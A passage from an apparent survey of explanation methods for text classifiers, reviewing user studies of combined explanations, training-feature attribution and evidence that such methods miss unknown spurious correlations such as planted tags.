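The probes examined a neural network that attributed texts to one of five authors. Their F1 scores, which balance misses and false alarms, were 0.84 to 0.90 for detecting common sequences of parts of speech and 0.98 for separating letters from other works. These results show only that the information is present in the network, but Setzu and colleagues treated the grammatical ones as evidence that the network uses syntax. They were more careful about genre, describing the result as a warning that the network might be exploiting it.

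For the example-based explanations, the researchers used both kinds of classifier to decide whether a letter about the crusades was by Dante. Both correctly classified it as not by Dante, and both retrieved the same two letters, one by Boccaccio as the nearest text not by Dante and one by Dante as the nearest text that was. One classifier compared counts of short character sequences and the other compared neural representations, so the shared results may reflect the collection of texts more than either classifier. The researchers found common religious and political references, but acknowledged that readers must mostly find such connections themselves.

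The study concluded that the explanations were "still largely insufficient" and that combining the methods "would mitigate, but not resolve" the problem. This was a judgement, as the study did not test a combined explanation or include users. Each family of methods explained a different task, so a scholar could not, for example, use the genre probe to interpret the letters retrieved by classifiers trained to recognize Dante.

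Newer software makes it easier to apply several methods to one classifier. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that offers word rankings and concepts discovered automatically from a network's representations, with probes for chosen properties planned. In its illustrative scenario, a developer is debugging an emotion classifier. The word ranking looks plausible although some predictions are wrong. The concepts narrow the search by suggesting that the classifier confuses fear with sadness, but the developer has to inspect the data to discover that two sources number the emotions differently.

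## Showing several explanations side by side

The simplest way to combine explanations is to show them on one screen and let the user integrate them. Two user studies have tested this for text classifiers. In a 2020 study, combining four explanations did not clearly help people predict the classifier's output, but in a 2024 study, pairing two kinds of evidence about a puzzling word gave the best results. Participants in the two studies had very different tasks, which explains much of the difference in results.

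### Four explanations of a film review

Hase and Bansal used a neural network that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with 81 percent accuracy. A second network predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000. For each network, they tested four explanation methods and a composite that displayed all four:

- LIME listed five words and their weights.
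- Anchor gave a rule, made of words that would probably keep the label the same.
- The prototype method showed the most similar of 40 learned prototypes for the predicted class, with up to six words behind the match.
- The decision boundary method changed the text step by step until the label flipped.

Every student took each test twice. In the forward test, they studied 16 texts with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for new texts. They then studied the same 16 texts with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for edited texts, first without and then with explanations of the originals. The network was wrong on half of the texts, so students could not do well just by judging the sentiment themselves.

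Some of the 32 students took a second test with different data, giving 39 usable tests and 2,166 responses in total. They averaged 62.7 percent on film reviews before seeing explanations.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy, in points | 95% interval | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | −8.6 to +10.6 | 4.78 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | −7.7 to +11.1 | 3.86 |
| Prototypes | +3.68 | −6.0 to +13.4 | 4.45 |
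| Decision boundary | −1.93 | −15.2 to +11.3 | 3.85 |
| All four | +3.80 | −7.3 to +14.9 | 4.47 |

The composite's p-value was .486, so if it had no effect, chance would produce a change this large about half the time. But the interval includes a gain of almost 15 points, which would take students from 63 to 78 percent. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the composite helps.

The study provides even weaker evidence on whether the composite beats its best part. The composite leads prototypes by 0.12 points, and a rough calculation from the two intervals puts the margin of error at about 15 points either way. The comparison is also not quite like for like, because Hase and Bansal built the composite's prototypes on the frozen layers of the original network and showed only the final step of the composite's decision boundary display.

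The intervals are wide because few people took part. The composite's 320 responses on film reviews came from a handful of students, and answers from the same student tend to resemble each other. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so reducing this margin from 11 points to 3 would take about 14 times as much data. No group repeated the tests without explanations, so part of any gain could come from seeing the same texts a second time.

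For income, LIME alone improved accuracy by 11.3 points (p = .014), while the composite, which included LIME, improved it by only 0.3. The other three explanations may have distracted students from LIME, but the 11-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it could also be due to chance.

Students gave the composite the second-highest rating on both datasets, behind LIME. Across both datasets, it raised accuracy by 7.4 points in the counterfactual test (p = .122), where students could see the explanation while answering. It lowered accuracy by 2.1 points in the forward test, where they had to remember what they had learned from the 16 explained texts. Prototypes alone raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test (p = .032), but Hase and Bansal ran 20 such comparisons, and chance would produce about one result below .05.

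### Why "problems" can predict praise

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied words whose effect on a classifier puzzles people. In their classifiers of Amazon reviews, "problems" counted towards a positive rating, because reviewers often write "without any problems". "Fit" counted towards a negative one, because buyers mainly mention fit when a product doesn't fit.

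The researchers showed 300 crowdworkers four such words each. For every word, participants had to choose the sentiment it predicts, list situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and decide whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. Six groups of 50 had different tools:

- no tools
- examples: 25 positive and 25 negative training reviews containing the word
- phrase patterns: common phrases such as "no more problems" on the positive side and "problems since" on the negative side
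- label counts: a pie chart of how many training reviews with the word were positive and how many negative
- examples and label counts
- phrase patterns and label counts

The table shows where each group did significantly better than the group without tools.

| Tools | Right sentiment | "Consider this word" | Valid situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | no | yes | yes |
| Phrase patterns | yes | no (p = .056) | yes |
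| Label counts | yes | yes | no |
| Examples and counts | yes | yes | no |
| Patterns and counts | yes | yes | yes |

Examples alone probably failed on sentiment because the researchers chose 25 reviews for each side, so participants could not tell which use of the word was more common. The pie chart showed this almost directly but gave no reason, and people who had only the chart rated their understanding no higher than people with no tools did. Both combinations raised ratings of understanding, helpfulness and trust. Patterns with counts was the only set of tools that improved all three measures in the table.

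Qu and colleagues concluded that combining tools works best. But their statistical tests compared each group with the group that had no tools, and did not directly compare a combination with the better of its two tools. The evidence of mitigation is therefore indirect.

The "consider this word" score has a further weakness. Participants earned it only by choosing the right sentiment and then saying that the AI should use the word, so

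score = share who chose the right sentiment × share of those who said yes

Without tools, the score came to 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. The right answer was always yes, because the researchers had picked only words that the classifiers needed. Suppose that 90 percent of people who see a pie chart choose the right sentiment, and 80 percent of those say yes. The score would rise to 72 percent even if nobody knew why the word mattered. Something like this may have happened with examples alone, which raised the score significantly without significantly improving sentiment judgments, suggesting that people became more willing to say yes. Qu and colleagues warn that counts can lead people to accept a word as predictive "without understanding why". Including some words that the classifier barely uses, for which the right answer is no, would have helped to separate understanding from persuasion.

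The lists of situations are better evidence of understanding, but they show that participants understood the reviews more than the classifier. These classifiers gave each word a single weight, whatever the words around it. Someone who has seen "without any problems" may assume that the classifier recognizes the phrase, but "problems" counts just as positively in "problems since day one". The researchers had also removed stopwords, very common words that usually include "no". A participant could therefore explain correctly why "problems" appears in positive reviews and still mispredict the classifier's rating for "Problems with this charger". The study didn't ask anyone to make such a prediction.

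### When a second explanation helps

The pie chart and the phrases worked well together because each provided information the other lacked. The chart showed which class the word indicated, and the phrases suggested why. Hase and Bansal's four explanations all described the same prediction and could all leave the same question unanswered.

This happened with the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the network rated positive. It rated the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. Anchor's rule consisted of the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied to the edited version. LIME gave five words weights under 0.04 each, against a baseline of 0.91, which suggested that editing them would matter little. The decision boundary method gave a different negative sentence, containing "sappy" and "unique", with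 nothing to connect it to the new edit. The prototype was a review of another film, with no important words marked. After the students saw explanations, 7 of 13 responses were right, and no method had improved on their earlier answers. Someone with all four explanations would still not have known which of the three changed words could flip the label.

The classifiers matter too. Each word has one weight in Qu and colleagues' model, so a question about the word "problems" has one answer. In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the rest of the sentence, and a few explanations cannot cover every possible edit. Qu and colleagues' participants also had an easier task, because they answered questions about a word while looking at evidence about that word. Hase and Bansal's participants had to predict how the network would classify a text that came without an explanation.

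Some explanations may also be too uninformative to improve any combination. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes a test in which 30 crowdworkers, in three groups, tried to predict a film review classifier's output. The group that had seen LIME explanations was right 68 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for attention weights and 75 percent for random explanations. Groups of about ten people are too small to rank the three kinds of explanation reliably, but there was no sign that the real explanations helped.

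*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) proposes letting participants in user studies query the classifier by editing a text and watching how the prediction and explanation change. A student who could replace "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" one at a time would soon see which replacement affected the prediction.

### The missing test of probing

Neither study included probing. No published user test appears to give people word rankings, probes and training examples for the same text classifier.

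Researchers have only recently tested whether people can use explanations of a classifier's representations. According to *ConSim* (2025), no earlier work had measured simulatability for concept-based explanations of a network's representations. In a study later that year, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, participants used such explanations to predict the outputs of text classifiers. They saw one method's explanation at a time, so the study does not cover combinations.

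In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison across families of explanation, using language models instead of people to predict text classifiers' outputs. They explained the classifiers with LIME, with concepts that software discovered in the representations, and with written justifications. Three of the four language models predicted the outputs slightly better with explanations, and the fourth did worse with them. The researchers tested each type of explanation separately.

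Their main finding is that language models can score well on this kind of test without explanations. On several datasets, the models scored above 70 percent when they knew only the task and the names of the classes. Always giving the true label would have scored 50 percent, because the classifier got half of the test texts wrong. The models apparently made many of the same mistakes as the classifier, and explanations changed few of their answers. To prevent this, testers can replace the class names with codes such as "Class_1", but Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the codes mean. A fake explanation that did only this beat every real concept method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier works. A language model's score is therefore poor evidence of what people would learn from the same explanations, separately or together.

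### Asking for explanations in conversation

A tool can let users ask for one explanation at a time instead of showing them all at once. Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *InterroLang*, built a dialogue system for three language tasks, including hate speech detection. Users type questions and get word scores, edited texts that change the prediction, similar training texts or written justifications. The system has no probes. It finds similar texts with a separate model that compares sentences, because influence functions required too much computation. The

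 similar texts therefore do not depend on the classifier.

Six people, including four of the paper's authors, tried to predict the models' outputs for nine texts each. They received explanations in random order and, after each one, could either guess or ask for the next. They took about four turns on average, and 84 to 95 percent of their guesses were right, depending on the type of explanation. Feldhus and colleagues found very few cases in which one explanation was enough and concluded that combinations are essential.

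That conclusion does not follow from the numbers, because no participants made predictions without explanations. The hate speech model was right 81 percent of the time, so a participant who recognized hate speech would have predicted most of its outputs correctly. The explanations also covered the same texts whose outputs participants had to predict, and a list of insults that count towards "offensive" reveals the output.

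Newer systems use a language model to run the conversation. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), the model interprets the user's question and chooses from a fixed set of explanation methods, which reduces the risk that it invents an explanation. The project aims to correct users who read more into an explanation than it supports.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SimXAI*, measured how much a better conversation can help. They replaced the conversational part of TalkToModel, an older dialogue tool, with a language model and kept the explanations the same. Thirty people without special training used both versions to answer questions about a model that works on diabetes data. They got 59.0 percent right with the old version and 92.1 percent with the new one, in fewer turns. This is a large gain on an objective test. However, the explanations contained all the answers, so the test measured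 whether people could find and read them. Participants did not have to predict what the model would do with a new case. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the language model can accurately report a misleading explanation.

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 participants a deliberately flawed model of bike rentals and charts of how each feature affected its predictions. One group could also consult a language model, and the other had a fixed list of questions and answers. When tested later without help, participants answered about 48 percent of questions about the model correctly and located its errors about 33 percent of the time. Both scores were well above chance, and neither differed between the groups. The results are preliminary, and participants made only modest use of either kind of help, so people who engage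 more might still benefit.

### When a language model narrates the results

A language model can also describe the results of several methods in prose. ELIA, presented in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026), comes closest to covering all three families, and it explains a model that generates text. One page scores the words of the prompt and retrieves similar training documents. Another compares the prompt's representation with the average representations for different kinds of task, such as translation or naming capitals. A third traces how features inside the network influence each other. A second model, which can read images, turns the charts into text.

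For the prompt "The capital of France is", the word scores single out "France", the prompt's representation resembles those of other prompts about capitals, and the trace shows features for countries becoming active in successive layers. Eidt and Feldhus present these results as pieces of evidence a user can combine.

Eighteen computer science students tried ELIA and answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Novices got 95 percent right and experts 100 percent. No group worked without the narration, so the scores do not show that it helped, and the questions may have been easy. Each question covered only one page, so the test did not measure whether students could combine the three analyses. In interviews, students asked for more guidance, and they had often relied on the person running the session for context.

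The narration can also introduce errors. An automatic check of ELIA's text confirmed between 87 and 100 percent of its factual statements, depending on the analysis. The check only compares the text with the analysis it describes, so it cannot detect an analysis that misrepresents the model.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, ran a larger experiment but measured only people's perceptions. They showed 128 participants seven explanation charts, with and without a language model's description. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the description, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The only text example, a heatmap over a person's biography, had the smallest gain in perceived understanding, 0.19 points, perhaps because people already found it easy to read. Each chart came from a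 single method, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a description, not of combining methods.

Almost all of the gain in trust went along with the gain in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues accept that this could reflect either real understanding or the illusion of it. Another reason for caution is that they told the language model to end by explaining how the chart helps real users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. For a chart about faulty circuit boards, participants read that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. Reading this could make people trust a prediction without learning anything about how the model reached it.

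Some evidence suggests that narration can improve measured understanding. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project, XAIstories, in which people who read stories based on SHAP scores tended to understand the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw scores. In the paper's own experiment with 320 people, narratives did not make decisions noticeably more accurate than a bare prediction did, but people followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The same language model made the predictions and wrote the explanations, so its narratives did not summarize a ranking, a probe or a set of training examples.

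## Tracing a prediction to words inside training examples

A user who sees a word ranking next to a retrieved training review still has to guess how the two are related. A chained combination connects them automatically by using the output of one explanation method as the input of another. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour et al.) chains influence estimates with word scores in a method called training-feature attribution, which highlights words in training texts instead of words in the text being classified.

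### From influential texts to influential words

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose some texts whose predictions need explaining, such as ones the classifier gets wrong.
2. For each text t, score every training text z by its influence on the prediction, or by its similarity to t inside the classifier. Keep the training texts with the highest and lowest scores.
3. Calculate how quickly that score changes with each word of the training text. This is the gradient ∇ₓ I(z, t), where x stands for the words of z.
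4. Highlight the words with the largest gradients, or count which words most often come top across the retrieved texts.
5. Edit the suspicious words in other texts and see whether the predictions change.

A variant replaces the gradients with a simple linear model trained to distinguish the most influential texts from the least influential by the words they contain. The words with the largest weights are the explanation.

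Take the simplified classifier that used only two features, whether a review denies a fault and whether it mentions a charger. Suppose that "No faults with this charger" is one of the influential training reviews for "No problems with this charger". Most readers would guess that the denial matters. The classifier's error is 0.2 on both reviews, so the influence of −2.5 splits into two parts:

denial: −0.2 × 12.5 × 0.2 = −0.5

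charger: −0.2 × 50 × 0.2 = −2

Four-fifths of the influence comes from the mention of a charger, because charger reviews are rare in the training data. Highlighting "charger" would correct the reader's guess. (The full gradient also reflects how each feature changes the error on the training review, but "charger" is still the feature that adds support.)

The highlight doesn't show why the word matters, which could mislead the reader here. This classifier also gives 0.8 to "Without any problems for a year", so mentioning a charger does not raise the rating. "Charger" affected the classifier more than any other part of the training review, but the classifier does not rely on the word. Only the last step of the procedure would reveal the difference.

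### Ratings, shared words and punctuation

Pezeshkpour and colleagues first looked for a known pattern. Some film reviews contain a rating such as "8/10", which lets a classifier predict the sentiment without using the rest of the text. The researchers trained a BERT classifier on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that all contained a rating. Changing the rating to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones flipped 38 percent of the predictions, so the classifier was using the ratings.

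Each method then returned five words per review. The table shows how often they included a number from 1 to 10.

| Method | Number in the top five |
|---|---|
| Random words | 1.7% |
| Influential texts, all words counted equally | 0% |
| Plain gradients | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 78% |
| Similar texts + plain gradients | 84% |
| Similar texts + integrated gradients | 53% |
| Similar texts + linear model | 99% |
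| Influential texts + plain gradients | 98% |
| Influential texts + integrated gradients | 78% |
| Influential texts + linear model | 48% |

Three of the six hybrids beat integrated gradients, one tied with it and two did worse. With 100 reviews, the lead of 84 over 78 percent could be due to chance, but the gaps at the extremes are too large for that. The linear model produced both the best and the worst hybrid, depending on how the researchers chose the training texts. A developer looking for an unknown fault would not have these results to help choose a hybrid. The researchers themselves chose influential texts with plain gradients only after seeing the results on known patterns.

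The next test used sentence pairs, for which the classifier predicts whether one sentence follows from the other. Classifiers often predict that it does merely because the sentences share words, as in "The banker is in a tall building" and "The banker is tall". Ranking the words of such a pair does not reveal this pattern, because every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Training pairs are more varied, so highlights on their shared words can reveal it.

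The researchers checked whether the top highlighted word in a training pair appeared in both sentences. With plain gradients, it did 71.6 percent of the time for similar texts and 37.9 percent for influential texts, compared with 16.7 percent for random words. On film ratings, influential texts had done better than similar texts with the same gradients. The test is lenient, since a person might not notice the pattern even when the top word appears in both sentences.

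For hate speech, the researchers did not know in advance what they would find, and they noticed nothing unusual when they read the influential tweets. They then counted the top words across misclassified tweets, leaving out known hateful terms. With the hybrid, these words were "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Masking "white" flipped 33.3 percent of predictions, and masking each of the others flipped between 5.0 and 13.6 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for a random word.

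This confirms that the classifier reacts to these words but does not show that chaining was necessary. An ordinary word ranking of the same tweets produced "you", "@", "the" and several punctuation marks, and masking those flipped 7.1 to 13.6 percent of predictions. "White" and "trash" also form an insult together, so relying on them is less clearly a fault than relying on punctuation.

The method also helped expose a fault in a classifier that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. For questions like "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training questions had the same form. In half the test questions containing "same", the linear model ranked that word among its top ten. The researchers then changed the questions to "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, but only 23 percent changed. They had first noticed the pattern by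 reading the influential examples, so the word scores mainly supported a suspicion they already had.

Training-feature attribution can also reveal a pattern that is missing from the input. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to training pictures of sheep. The resulting classifier often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, a standard heatmap of the test picture highlighted the sheep, while training-feature attribution highlighted the red square in an influential training picture. Ranking the test picture's pixels could not have revealed the square, because that picture did not contain it. Similarly, a text classifier could rate a review negative because it lacks a stock phrase that most positive training reviews contain.

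### Nine people looking for planted patterns

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also ran a user study with nine graduate students who had experience with similar models. The researchers planted patterns in film reviews, for example by inserting adjectives such as "cinematic" or "bizarre" into positive training reviews. Other patterns used first names or pronouns. The patterns almost determined the label in the training data but were unreliable in the test data.

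Each student did three tasks, each with a different explanation method and type of pattern. In each task, they saw explanations for ten misclassified reviews and could type in their own texts to see what the classifier predicted.

| Explanation | Patterns found | Queries to the classifier | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
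| Hybrid | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

In this study, unlike those of side-by-side explanations of film and product reviews, the combination clearly outperformed each single method tested. The hybrid meets the condition for mitigation, at 47.0 percent against 31.6. The comparison was probably a demanding test of the hybrid, because it used plain gradients while the students' word rankings came from integrated gradients, which had done better at finding film ratings.

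The evidence is still limited, because each percentage comes from only nine people. If one or two of them had found everything instead of nothing, that alone could produce the 15-point lead, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The researchers paired methods with types of pattern at random, so with so few people, one method could have had the easier patterns by chance. Students also spent more time and made more queries with the hybrid. The highlights may have given them more ideas to test, or the extra effort itself may have helped.

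The study provides no evidence that the hybrid is adequate. The researchers did not set a required level in advance, and the students missed more than half of the patterns even though they knew they were looking for specific words linked to sentiment and the planted words were strong predictors.

No group saw influential examples and a word ranking side by side, without chaining. We therefore can't tell whether students benefited from seeing words highlighted inside the training texts or just from having both kinds of information. If they did equally well with separate explanations, a developer could use existing tools and avoid the extra errors that chaining can introduce.

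The method also needs a validation set that exposes the pattern, which the researchers call its biggest caveat. Every review in the ratings test contained a rating, and the students saw only reviews that the classifier got wrong. A developer whose test data have the same bias as the training data may find few or no mistakes to trace.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) avoids this by starting from the training texts. A language model proposes patterns and writes each one as a short computer test, such as whether a text contains "never". Statistical checks keep the patterns that predict a label. Another model then edits a pattern out of a text while preserving the meaning, to test whether the classifier's prediction changes. For sentence pairs, these edits confirmed that a BERT classifier used nine of ten candidate patterns and a classifier based on RoBERTa, a related model, used six.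 The method uses neither word rankings nor influence estimates, so it is an alternative to chaining them.

### Errors passed along the chain

If the influence estimate retrieves the wrong training texts, the gradients will highlight words in those texts, and the user won't be able to tell from the result that anything is wrong. Bacha and George had problems with both retrieval and highlighting in their work on pictures. They found that influence functions often returned atypical pictures, so they switched to a simpler measure of how closely two pictures' gradients align. The gradients of individual pixels were noisy, so they averaged these gradients over about 50 slightly altered copies of each training picture.

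To save computation, Pezeshkpour and colleagues calculated influence using only BERT's last layer, which may make training-feature attribution for text less reliable. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) found in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* that using only the last layer works poorly for text classifiers. Texts share much of the processing in that layer, so many appear to have a large influence even though their effects cancel out.

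Yeh and colleagues tested this by removing between 10 and 100 of the 50,000 comments used to train a toxicity classifier, choosing those that most supported its prediction, and then retraining it. The classifier's score for the correct label fell by an average of 0.013 when they calculated influence from the last layer, and by 0.100 when they applied the same method to the first layer. They did not test the influence measure used in training-feature attribution, so it is uncertain how much the same problem affects that method.

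Their first-layer method also produces word scores directly, without a second explanation method. Leaving aside a sign and a sum over stages of training, it computes

influence of z on t = Σ gᵥ(z) · gᵥ(t)

where the sum runs over the words v that appear in both texts, and gᵥ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the list of numbers for that word. In one example, a training comment contained both "lazy" and "end". For one test comment, "lazy" accounted for 7.6 of the comment's total influence of 9.2, and for another, "end" accounted for 3.12 of 3.45. The same training text can therefore matter for different reasons.

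The scores also depend on context. "Not" scored 0.34 between two sentence pairs that both used it to negate "like", but −0.05 when one pair used it in "not only". However, a word that appears in just one of the texts gets no score. "No problems with this charger" and "Without any problems for a year" share only "problems". If the classifier had learned that "no" and "without" have the same function, this could affect the scores only through "problems" and the markers that the network adds to the start and end of every text, so a reader could not tell from the scores that negation was involved.

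A chain can also fail because it selects texts before examining their words. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, so that they knew which training documents were responsible for each answer. The evidence was in a few words of each document, and the usual practice of averaging over all the words hid it. With one simple influence method, averaging recovered 1 percent of the right documents, while using only the ten highest-scoring words or word pieces in each document recovered 30 percent.

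Part of the remaining problem was the loss. When a model gives probability p to the correct word, the gradient of the usual loss is

∇(−ln p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−ln [p / (1 − p)])

The factor 1 − p shrinks the gradient when the model is confident, leaving only a fifth of it at p = 0.8. Yu and colleagues changed the loss to remove this factor. This change alone raised recovery to 35 percent, and combining it with using only the top ten words raised recovery to 100 percent. On another benchmark, changing the loss still helped a lot, but selecting the top words made a difference of at most six points. They did not test text classifiers, but their results suggest scoring the words before choosing the texts, because a chain that first discards the right document cannot highlight anything in it.

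Other recent work scores the words in influential texts but does not test whether these scores help people. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* describes a method that can score single words as well as whole texts. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library, can split some influence scores by word, but this feature is not documented for every method.

### Using a probe to choose the examples

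Influence estimates can also be combined with probes. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) starts with a direction v that represents a concept, such as the weights of a linear probe. It replaces the gradient of the loss on the explained text in the influence formula with the gradient of v · h, which measures how strongly the representation h expresses the concept. For the charger review, this would find the training reviews that most affected how strongly the classifier represents negation.

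The experiments used language models rather than classifiers, trained on four datasets in which half the examples were flawed, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining reduced harmful behaviour more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. A shortcut that only compares each training text's representation with the probe direction was 20 times faster, but sometimes failed when the training data were unlike the behaviour of interest, as with a dataset of flawed maths answers.

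This chain has the main weakness of probing, since the classifier may represent negation without using it to rate reviews. In that case, removing the highest-scoring reviews and retraining would change what the probe finds but not the prediction. Kowal and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the retrained models' behaviour, and anyone applying the method to a text classifier would need to do the same.

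### Using feature scores to choose the examples

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, chain the methods in the opposite direction from training-feature attribution. Feature scores determine which examples people see. The researchers tested the method on images of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that participants were unlikely to know:

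1. Use LIME to find the parts of training images that most affect the network's predictions for each digit.
2. Keep the parts that recur and that SAGE, which measures importance across many images, also rates highly. Each part becomes a mask Mᵢ.
3. Build a typical image P of each digit by taking the median value of every pixel.
4. For a new image, compare each training image N of the predicted digit with P, and show the three with the lowest scores.

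The score is

Σ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

where ⊙ keeps only the pixels inside the mask. A low score means that the training image is typical in the areas that matter to the network.

In the study, 98 people judged 36 predictions, half of which were wrong. One group saw examples chosen this way, and the other saw ordinary nearest neighbours.

| Measure | Feature-guided examples | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
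| Predictions judged correctly | 70% | 65% |
| Rating of wrong predictions (5 = correct) | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Rating of right predictions (5 = correct) | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Seconds per prediction | 12.9 | 15.7 |

People became better at spotting errors without becoming more suspicious of correct predictions. They did not find the feature-guided examples more helpful or trust the system more. The combination therefore modestly improved decisions compared with one of its component methods. The study had no group that saw only LIME's highlights, so it does not show that the combination works better than its best component.

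The gain is also weak evidence of faithfulness. The image being explained affects the score only through its predicted digit, so the formula as written would select the same three examples for every image that the network assigned to that digit. These examples help people by showing what the digit normally looks like. Three typical images chosen without LIME or SAGE might have worked as well, but Ford and Keane did not test this.

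The method would need changes to work on text. A pixel-by-pixel median makes sense for centred digits, but positions in one review don't correspond to positions in another, so a text version would have to build its typical example from representations.

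## Finding a flaw the user does not already suspect

The nine students who searched film reviews for planted patterns knew they were there. Someone checking a new classifier before release usually has no such hint. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much the hint matters. They planted faults in image classifiers and examined three kinds of explanation: feature ranking, influential training examples, and TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user names.

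### A hospital tag on an X-ray

One classifier sorted X-rays of children's hands into five age groups. The researchers stamped a hospital's tag on the training images from one group, so the classifier could learn to identify that group by the tag instead of the bones. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background. They ran similar tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

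To test whether a network relied on the tag, the researchers added the tag to images from other groups and counted how often the prediction switched to the tagged group. They classed a network as faulty if the prediction switched more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10 percent of the time. They then compared explanations in three ways.

| Measure | Explanation | Compared with | A high score means |
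|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty network, image with tag | An ideal explanation that marks only the tag | The tag is easy to find |
| Cause for concern | Faulty network, image without tag | Sound network, image without tag | Nothing warns the user |
| False alarm | Sound network, image with tag | Faulty network, image with tag | A sound network can look faulty |

For feature ranking, which produces a heatmap of the image, the score is a standard measure of visual similarity. Values of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. These are the results for tagged hand X-rays:

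| Measure | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

Guided backpropagation, a variant of gradients that discards negative values, was best at marking a known tag, but its heatmaps looked much the same whether or not the network was faulty. All the methods partly highlighted the tag even when the network did not use it, and they marked the blurred background poorly even when the image contained it.

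The other two methods had low cause-for-concern scores, which means that their heatmaps of ordinary images differed between faulty and sound networks. A developer could hardly use this difference, because they have only one network and no sound version to compare it with, and a heatmap of an untagged image cannot mark the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods do not reveal an unknown tag.

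TCAV distinguished faulty from sound networks when the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, but not when they tested the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would check, they found no significant difference. Influential examples also revealed the tag only if the user started from a tagged image. A faulty network's top training examples for that image contained more tagged images.

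The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge dog breed classifiers. They rated how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants were warned about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning |
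|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no method led people to reject the faulty classifiers. The explanations made them significantly less enthusiastic, but the 3 they gave is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential examples also gave sound classifiers a 3. With a warning, only TCAV led people to reject a faulty classifier, and only when the signal was visible.

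### Why the methods fail together

All three methods can reveal the flaw only if the user chooses the right thing to examine. A heatmap can mark the tag only if the user picks an image that has one and asks about the class linked to it. To test for the tag with TCAV, someone must name it as a concept and collect examples of it. Influential examples reveal the tag if the user starts from a tagged image and notices that the retrieved images have tags too.

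The same thing could easily happen with text. Suppose a batch of negative training reviews came from an app that adds "Sent from my phone", and the charger classifier learned to rate any review with this line as negative. The review "No problems with this charger" doesn't contain the line, so the ranking would still put "no" and "problems" on top, a probe would still find negation, and the nearest training reviews would still be positive. All three results could be correct, and the developer still wouldn't learn anything about the app.

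If the line appears in one review in 1,000 and the developer inspects 50, the chance that at least one of them contains it is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percent. A better ranking method cannot raise this figure, and similar or influential examples will usually depend on the same lucky draw. Adding a probe helps only if the developer thinks of app signatures as something to probe for. The methods' failures are therefore far from independent, and independence was what made the overlap calculation look so favourable. There are exceptions, such as the sheep pictures in which training-feature attribution exposed a red square that was missing from the test picture. Even there, the investigation started from a visible mistake.

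The results from Adebayo and colleagues are a good reason to expect that a combination of the methods would share these failures, but the study tested each method separately and used images rather than text.

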